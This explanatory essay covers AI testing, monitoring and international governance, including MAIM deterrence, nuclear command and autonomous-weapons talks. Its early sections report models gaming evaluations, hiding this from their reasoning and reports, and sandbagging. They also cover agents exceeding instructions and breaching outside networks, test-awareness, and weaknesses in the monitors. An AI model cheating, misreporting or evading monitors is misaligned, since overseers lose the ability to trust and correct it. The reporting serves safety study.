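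During the British pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The reason may have been the pause or uncertainty about whether American rules allow sharing. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. But Britain had no way to make Anthropic submit Mythos 5.1, even though the Mythos family had caused most of the trouble in July.

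### Why loss of control gets fewer tests

Testers look for signs of loss of control. In 2025 the British institute built a benchmark for early signs that models could copy themselves, and tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The British government also funds research on loss of control. But the American order sets a threshold only for cyberattacks, and the best evidence so far of agents exceeding their instructions came from tests meant to measure something else.

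One reason is that misuse is easier to measure than loss of control. In a cyber test, the model either finds the protected data or doesn't, and testers can compare its score with a human expert's. To assess loss of control, testers need to know what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to escape correction. Offering a real opportunity would be reckless, and the model might recognise that a simulated one was fake.

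Security agencies already employ hackers and weapons scientists who can write tests for misuse, but none has staff with long experience of machines that resist control.

Officials also prefer tests whose results they can act on, and misuse has more obvious remedies than a model that exceeds its instructions. If a model gives dangerous help with biology, the developer can block those questions or restrict the model to users it has vetted. Filtering users' requests does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, because no user has asked for anything forbidden.

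Models make testing harder by cheating, which the AI Security Institute defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Cheating can also distort the results of ability tests, since a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have solved a hard problem.

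If tests before release cannot settle how a model will behave, somebody has to monitor it afterwards. The usual method is to have another AI model read what an agent does, and often the reasoning it writes while planning, and block harmful actions before they take effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the British institute's researchers on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

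*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it otherwise would. But if it suspects a test nearly every time, testers have almost no unsuspecting behaviour for comparison, so good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

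A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will also miss cheating that doesn't appear in the reasoning, and may accept a bad justification that sounds plausible. It can still catch harmful actions directly, as the British institute's security staff did in July when they noticed unusual traffic leaving their systems, though only after the agent had approached real people.

### From voluntary tests to a power to block

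The accord that the White House presented on 29 September, alongside the order renaming AI, kept to voluntary cooperation and is open to the same objections as the June order. Levi and colleagues note that some commentators had thought voluntary testing too weak for the threat. Conner thought that companies could not really refuse. Both objections may be right, because an arrangement that rests on informal pressure can be harsh towards a company the government dislikes and lenient towards one it favours.

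In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress replace such arrangements with law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would give the government power to block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

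The plan would move government scrutiny to an earlier stage. Axios reported in August that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That timing is sensible for misuse, because criminals and terrorists mostly have to wait for the release, but much less so for loss of control, because a developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before then, with access to valuable systems and fewer restrictions. The British institute similarly concluded from the summer's incidents that agents can cause harm inside a research setting even if no member of the public misuses them.

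Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge has some merit, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators that might ruin a small one, and the smaller laboratories already felt shut out in August. But if the government could block training, it would probably use that power first against the most advanced developers, including Anthropic. Conner, who has no model to sell, also wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

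Whether the power would work is a separate question from Sacks's charge. To block a training run, officials would have to judge a model before it exists, using forecasts and tests of earlier models. For cyberattacks, they could at least extrapolate from those models' scores. For loss of control, they have only a few incidents, some early benchmarks, and models that usually suspect they are being tested. A developer ordered to stop would dispute such evidence, and officials might wait so long for stronger evidence that the model would already be in use.

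## Deterrence, sabotage and agreements between rival states

A government can ban a dangerous training run at home, but not in a rival state. It can respond to a rival's project by trying to build superintelligence first, threatening or attacking the project, or negotiating. The choice depends largely on how much a state would gain from being first.

### Would the first state dominate the others?

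Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a position of unrivaled dominance on the world stage", with competitors far behind militarily. The claim that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would put one state in this position has five premises, each open to a serious objection.

The argument starts from the idea that AI will take over AI research and turn a small lead into a large one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's AI-assisted research. If it let a country do ten years of research in one, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND, expects many small steps instead. Mazarr also thinks AI will far surpass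 people in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one side the lead in every field. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the assumption that the companies are wrong.

The leader must also stay ahead. A rival that stole the model's weights would gain much of what the leader had built, and the Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart anyway, a point Hendrycks and Khoja take from Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Theft would help China less if it lacked the chips to run as many copies of the model as the leader.

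Better AI must then produce better weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about how quickly the leader could develop and field a series of new weapons than about any particular one. But Mazarr, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects many of the gains from advanced AI to take years to materialize. This objection is weaker for cyberweapons.

Even a huge lead in other weapons would not be decisive against a state that could still destroy the leading state's cities. To prevent that, the leading state would have to find almost every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, build a missile defence that let nothing through, or disable the enemy's command system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to RAND's collection on the AGI race, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such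 attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney adds that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even swarms of tiny drones sent to block the launchers would probably miss some. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads. The strongest objection to the argument is that a few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack.

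Finally, the leader must be able to control its system and want to use it against others. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from an "overwhelming" one that also makes victory possible with almost no loss to the winner. A state with only the first kind of advantage might decide that subduing a rival was not worth the lost trade or the remaining danger to its own cities. This would hardly reassure the rival, whose survival would depend on another government's calculation.

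Governments may act on the fear of domination even if some of these premises are false. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Guest (2026) therefore suggests that the United States demonstrate in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind a country once no one else was strong enough to enforce it. Designing the country's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments might help a little.

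### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to create stability, through what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to disrupt the project, and if every state expected this, none would dare to bid for dominance. They present MAIM partly as a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly as advice on how to do it more safely.

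Each side has to know what the other's laboratories are doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, cites Hendrycks's example of something that should trigger sabotage, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. To recognise such a fleet, a government would need to know where its rival's advanced chips are, what they are running and how much of the research people still direct. Spies and hackers would supply most of this information at first. States might later agree to verify chip locations and allow data centre inspections.

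Each side also has to be able to do damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think states already can. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The attacks would escalate gradually from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Beyond that, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early attacks would show that the attacker was serious while the rival still had time to back down. Delaney's more lurid list of what China might do to American projects includes hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers, and detonating a nuclear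 weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continent. Delaney considers the extreme steps much less likely than cyberattacks.

Two other policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness, accompany the threats. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal, compares AI chips to uranium. Governments would track where chips go, limit what the most advanced ones can do, and shut down smuggling routes. For the United States, competitiveness means making more chips at home because it depends heavily on Taiwan for them. This is in tension with deterrence, since a country that builds up its AI industry to keep up may look to its rival as if it is racing.

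The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. But MAIM works through attacks made in advance, not through retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why an AGI race might lack the nuclear brake. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that would win a prize V with probability π, bring destruction D if it failed, and cost I either way. The strike breaks even when

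πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is negligible, the prize must be worth 100 to justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of success, and 900 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. Submarines that an enemy cannot find therefore make a first strike unattractive by lowering its chance of success. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, and waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That result assumes the winner dominates completely, which Fearon's argument about countermeasures puts in doubt. If the assumption is right, rivals can restrain one another only before the race ends, as they would under MAIM.

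### When sabotage would pay

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, p the chance that the rival's project would end in disaster for the state considering an attack, D the loss in that case, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The state gains by sabotage when

s × p × D > C.

If p = 0.2, D = 100 and C = 8, the break-even point is s = 0.4. At s = 0.5, the attack prevents an expected loss of 10, which is more than C, so the state strikes. At s = 0.3, it prevents an expected loss of only 6, so the state holds back. The table shows how mistakes change the outcome.

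| What the attacker believes | What is true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, p = 0.2, gain of 10 | p is 0.1, gain of 5 | Needless strike |
| s = 0.5, p = 0.2, gain of 10 | s is 0.3, gain of 6 | Strike that costs more than it is worth |
| s = 0.5, p = 0.1, gain of 5 | p is 0.2, gain of 10 | No strike, although one would have paid |

The needless strike in the top row could happen if analysts mistook a large commercial training run for a bid for superintelligence. A threat can also fail because the two sides disagree about s. Suppose the attacker puts s at 0.5 and intends to carry out its threat, while the rival has moved some of its computers to protected sites and puts s at 0.3. The rival concludes that the threat is a bluff and carries on, so the attacker strikes. The threat has failed to prevent a conflict even though each government acted sensibly on its own estimate.

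If a government thinks its survival is at stake and sets D, the loss, at 1,000, it will strike whenever s is above 0.04, so it may attack on slim evidence and with a poor chance of success. The threat of retaliation makes sabotage less attractive. If it raises C from 8 to 25 in the original example, sabotage is never worthwhile, because even an attack certain to succeed would save only 20. A state that wants to race therefore has good reason to threaten severe retaliation.

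The formula also assumes that sabotage either works completely or fails, but an attack might only delay the rival. If a successful attack halved the chance of disaster, the gain at s = 0.5 would fall from 10 to 5, and the state would not attack.

### What the critics of MAIM say

Critics at RAND and MIRI accept that superintelligence could tempt states to attack one another, but doubt that threats of sabotage would keep them at peace. Mazarr and two other RAND researchers argued, in a critique Mazarr later restated, that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They expected each side to scrutinise the other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia". MIRI argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out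 the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects under any doctrine, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous. Both points are true, but MAIM would make mistakes more harmful because governments would be prepared to act on what they see.

The critics also say that the proposal has no clear red line, a threshold that a rival knows it must not cross. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Capabilities are general, so a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Its developers may not know how good it is, since they can improve it considerably after the main training run.

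Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors is a recognisable line, and that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, taking down a power grid is a hostile act wherever the line falls, whereas automating research is ordinary business for an AI company. Anthropic disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing as a description of its progress, and it would be hard to say what percentage should have alarmed the Chinese government.

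Dispersed computing makes the threat less credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run was sabotaged could restart from the last undamaged version of the model. MIRI's paper reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's projects, but that this had not yet halted AI development in any game its author had seen. Such games are weak evidence because they reflect the assumptions of their designers and players.

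The reply is that frontier development still needs very large data centres, and that a state would lose time and money by dispersing or protecting them. This is a fair point about the near future, but it weakens if developers learn to train models across many sites.

Analysts also disagree about how quickly AI could improve itself. MIRI considers it plausible that recursive self-improvement could outpace any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave plenty of time. The RAND researchers add that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so a threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to hurry. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those are easier to see and disrupt, but such a line would also restrict much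 useful AI.

The most serious charge is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. The RAND critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

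The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would work on a determined state, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can still help if it steers a rival away from the riskiest methods or makes it spend money on protection. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no power would dare to bid for dominance.

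For MAIM to work, data centres have to remain vulnerable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI paper, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Many experts want to prevent such sabotage. Those consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the top priority. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual sabotage and if the United States races for dominance, but they consider loss of control less likely under mutual sabotage. They rate both risks as low under an international halt, which they favour.

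Delaney roughly estimates the probability that sabotage, or the threat of it, would keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The estimates are 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, they give about 25 percent, even though each step seems more likely than not. These are one analyst's judgments, and they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

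RAND researchers have proposed making sabotage harder instead. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and make their data centres and societies better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and takes the Cold War as its model. Resilience is sensible if progress is gradual. But if recursive self-improvement gives one side a sudden lead, well-protected data centres would leave its rival with fewer ways to stop it short of a larger war.

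### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same fear as MAIM but recommend an agreement. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then be disastrous even for the country leading it.

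The leading country would first have to avoid a war. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. The United States could escape this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought that it could win the race itself. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second would require hiding a project of this size, which would be very hard. In the third, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This undermines Aschenbrenner's case for a lead comfortable enough to let the leading country slow down, because such a lead would alarm its rival most. Espionage would not solve the problem either, because the lead would disappear if China could steal the work, and China would have more reason to attack if it could not.

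The leader would also have to control what it built. To beat every army and every competing AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, or rivals would keep up. That would leave developers very little time to find control methods that still worked on the stronger system. Losing control would also do more harm, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

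Even a controlled superintelligence might not serve its country. The few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to stage a coup, even if it came from an American project to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs follow the paper's text, because its table prints the last two numbers in an unusual order.) Each country therefore does better by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 10 rather than 2, and if the rival races,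 racing yields 1 rather than 0.

Cooperation looks easy with these numbers. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, a state gets 10q on average by holding back and 2q + (1 − q) by racing, so it should hold back whenever q is above 1/9. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, because the government was confident it could control the system, q would have to be above 1/2. The case for holding back depends on governments believing that victory would be nearly as bad as defeat, which the people who want to race do not believe.

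The paper shows how a state might still choose to race. In its example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would take the 10 percent risk, even though it endangers everybody. An agreement could change that decision if it brought the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

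Cooperation then depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy. This seems doubtful in late 2026, when the companies with the most advanced models sell them to the public and use them to write their own code. MIRI's point that models that are better at programming are also better at AI research counts against this optimism as much as against MAIM.

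It also matters whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, and Mazarr notes that Chinese experts tend to expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If they are right, an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first might prompt China to start racing.

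### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one limit to military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check compliance.

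The Biden-Xi statement also covers less than the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to decide ordered retaliation, a person would have made the decision, as the Biden-Xi statement requires. The 2022 promise would also require people to be involved in producing the warning.

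The Trump administration repeated the broader American commitment in May 2026. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have all endorsed human control in some form. But the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to apply the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) noted that governments lacked a shared understanding of even basic terms such as "human control".

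The promise may be easy for most leaders to make, since few would want to hand such a decision to a machine, but Rendall and colleagues point out that automation might appeal to a weaker state that feared losing its ability to retaliate. They cite the Soviet Union, which built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear launch. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, more states might have that fear. The fear of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore weaken the one limit that Washington and Beijing have both endorsed.

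Requiring a human decision also offers little protection if the person relies too heavily on faulty AI advice. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (July 2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could manipulate it. They add that officials might trust it too much in a crisis, when they have little time to question its advice.

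The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

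The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

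Several governments that promise human control therefore voted against a resolution demanding it. RSIS links the votes to concerns about regulating how these states use nuclear weapons. The resolution's commitment to disarmament was probably unwelcome too. An Assembly resolution would not have bound them, so their opposition suggests that they want human control to remain a national policy that they can interpret themselves. The resolution also put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), which opened in September 2026.

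### Talks between the United States and China

The nuclear statement does not restrict the development of superintelligence, and as of late 2026 no agreement between the United States and China did. But around the time they disagreed at the Security Council in September, the two countries were discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

Such an arrangement would address one of the mistakes in the sabotage example. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese power company's network instead of Hugging Face's in July, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack, or taken it as evidence that a dangerous project was further along than it was. A quick message from Washington could correct such a mistake, if Beijing believed it.

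Notification requires much less trust than a promise not to build something. The country that suffers an incident can partly check the other side's explanation against its own network records. To check a rival's promise not to train a superintelligence, a government would have to find out what was happening in data centres it could not enter. But notification would not stop either country from racing, and a government that planned to sabotage its rival's AI would have no reason to give notice.

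## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they have never negotiated limits on superintelligence. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties had to decide in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty. Most wanted to, but the convention's rules let a few states block negotiations.

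### How the issue entered arms control

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. They argued that a fully autonomous weapon could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier and that nobody could fairly be punished for its mistakes. They therefore urged states to ban such weapons before armies adopted them. The following April, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Several of these groups had worked together on the treaties that banned landmines and cluster munitions.

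In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked every state to halt the testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until there were international rules. He conceded that a robot would not kill out of panic or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do. His deeper objection was that a machine should not have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies.

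Later that year the CCW's parties agreed to discuss the matter. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Moving the issue from a human rights body to an arms control forum brought in military lawyers and engineers who understood the weapons, and it also gave every military power a veto.

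In July 2015, AI researchers joined the debate with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released at a conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of them signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and need no rare materials, and called for a ban on offensive ones "beyond meaningful human control". Heyns had made a moral argument and Human Rights Watch a mostly legal one, but the researchers worried about an arms race and about terrorists and dictators getting the weapons, which are much closer to a defence ministry's concerns.

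### How one state can stop 127

The CCW dates from 1980. Its rules on specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, are in five protocols attached to a short main text. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that chose to accept it.

A new protocol has to pass through several stages:

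1. The parties give the expert group a mandate, which states what it may work on and for how long.
2. The group meets in Geneva and works through a draft that its chair has written. All parties can take part, and observers such as the ICRC can speak.
3. The group adopts a report and sends it to the parties' annual meeting or to a review conference, which takes place about every five years.
4. The parties decide whether to authorise negotiations.
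5. Negotiators agree on a text, the parties adopt it, and governments then choose whether to be bound.

Until that last choice, the parties decide everything by consensus. The chair asks whether any state objects, and the decision stands if none does. No state has to say yes, as it would in a unanimous vote. A single objection blocks the decision, however many states support it.

Suppose that 127 states want a mandate to "negotiate" and one will accept only a mandate to "discuss". If the 127 insist, the expert group has no mandate and stops meeting, whereas if they give way, it continues on the objector's terms. The majority usually gives way because it would lose years of work if the talks failed, while a state that is content with no new rules would lose little.

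A state that objects to a protocol has reasons to prevent it, even though it could stay out. Allies that joined might refuse to operate alongside the state's weapons, and its own public might ask why it had not joined.

Some states that are not trying to block the talks also defend consensus. Singapore's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them to another forum. The speeches appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

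The method worked in 1995, when the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, but few armed forces had wanted those lasers much. The pro-treaty writer Magnus Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the CCW's most recent protocol, on clearing up unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. In 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and approved the final report.

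### Two tiers

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. The group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

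The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 version) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon and the ICRC mention only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" arguably excludes landmines, since a pressure fuse does not identify anything.

Most states favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some of these weapons outright and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. A ship's missile defence gun and a drone that hunts for radar emitters would both be in the regulated tier.

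States disagree about which weapons belong in the prohibited tier. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects the user cannot predict. A much narrower version would ban only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully. Because the laws of war already forbid such weapons, this version would be easy to agree on but would change almost nothing.

The group adopted its final text by consensus in early September 2026. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Many of the states that had just agreed to it were disappointed, because a few delegations had demanded large changes in the last days. Speakers at the preparatory meeting listed what had survived and what had not:

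| Kept | Removed |
|---|---|
| A description of the weapons | Requirements that they be predictable and reliable |
| Confirmation that the laws of war apply | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons |
| The need for "control and human judgment" | Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Measures to reduce risk and bias | Legal reviews after a weapon has been modified |
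| Human responsibility and accountability | Traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a weapon did |
| | References to ethics |

Delegates disagreed on whether the text still contained the two tiers. France and Spain said it confirmed them, Brazil said the prohibitions had been diluted, and Cuba listed the two tiers among the elements that had been lost.

### What counts as meaningful human control

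The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Nearly everyone can support the phrase, since few governments would defend weapons that lack such control. It is harder to say what an operator must know and be able to do.

An operator supervising a missile defence gun may have three seconds to stop it from firing, which is hardly enough time to judge whether to. Another operator launches a drone that will search ten square kilometres for tanks and cannot be recalled. This operator has no power to intervene, but may have spent an hour checking that there are no civilians or civilian vehicles in the area. Which of them has more control depends on whether control means being able to stop the weapon or being able to foresee what it will do. A strict rule that operators must be able to intervene would ban the drone, while a strict rule that they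 must be able to foresee what it will do might allow it.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets the degree of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. The rolling text tried to combine this standard with that of human control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At a consultation the following January, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for one standard or the other (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

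According to Italy's delegate, the final text refers to "control and human judgment" that people can exercise "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could presumably mean setting a weapon's limits before launch. Russia also accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. Austria fears that this would produce many national interpretations. The ICRC called the lack of operational guidance a missed opportunity, because developers and soldiers would have general principles but little help applying them to a particular weapon.

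### Four arguments and the replies to them

Heyns's objection is now usually called the argument from dignity. A soldier can recognise a target as a person and decide not to fire, but a weapon that matches a heat signature to a target profile cannot. On this view, using such a weapon wrongs the people it kills even if it never makes a mistake, so better engineering would not meet the objection.

Critics reply that an artillery shell does not recognise anybody either, and that it makes no difference to the dead whether a person or a machine chose them. They add that if autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians, rejecting them for the sake of dignity would mean more civilian deaths. The comparison with artillery is imperfect, because an officer still decides to shell a particular place, though often with little idea of who is there. The point about saving lives is more serious, but relies on a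 safety record that no army has yet demonstrated. In any case, the dignity argument applies to weapons that target people and not to guns that shoot down missiles, which may be why the ICRC asks for a ban only on weapons that target people.

The argument from **accountability** is that there may be no guilty individual when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Suppose an autonomous drone hits an ambulance. The commander did not intend it, and the programmers did not foresee it. War crimes generally require intent or something close to recklessness, and a court cannot punish a drone.

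The usual answer is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose, as they always have been, and states for what their forces do. The September text partly adopts this view by affirming that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. That rules out blaming the machine but does not determine who is to blame. To tell a reckless launch from an unforeseeable fault, an investigator would need a record of what the drone detected and how it was set up, but the negotiators removed the requirement for such records.

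Opponents of a treaty mostly rely on existing humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon. It already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

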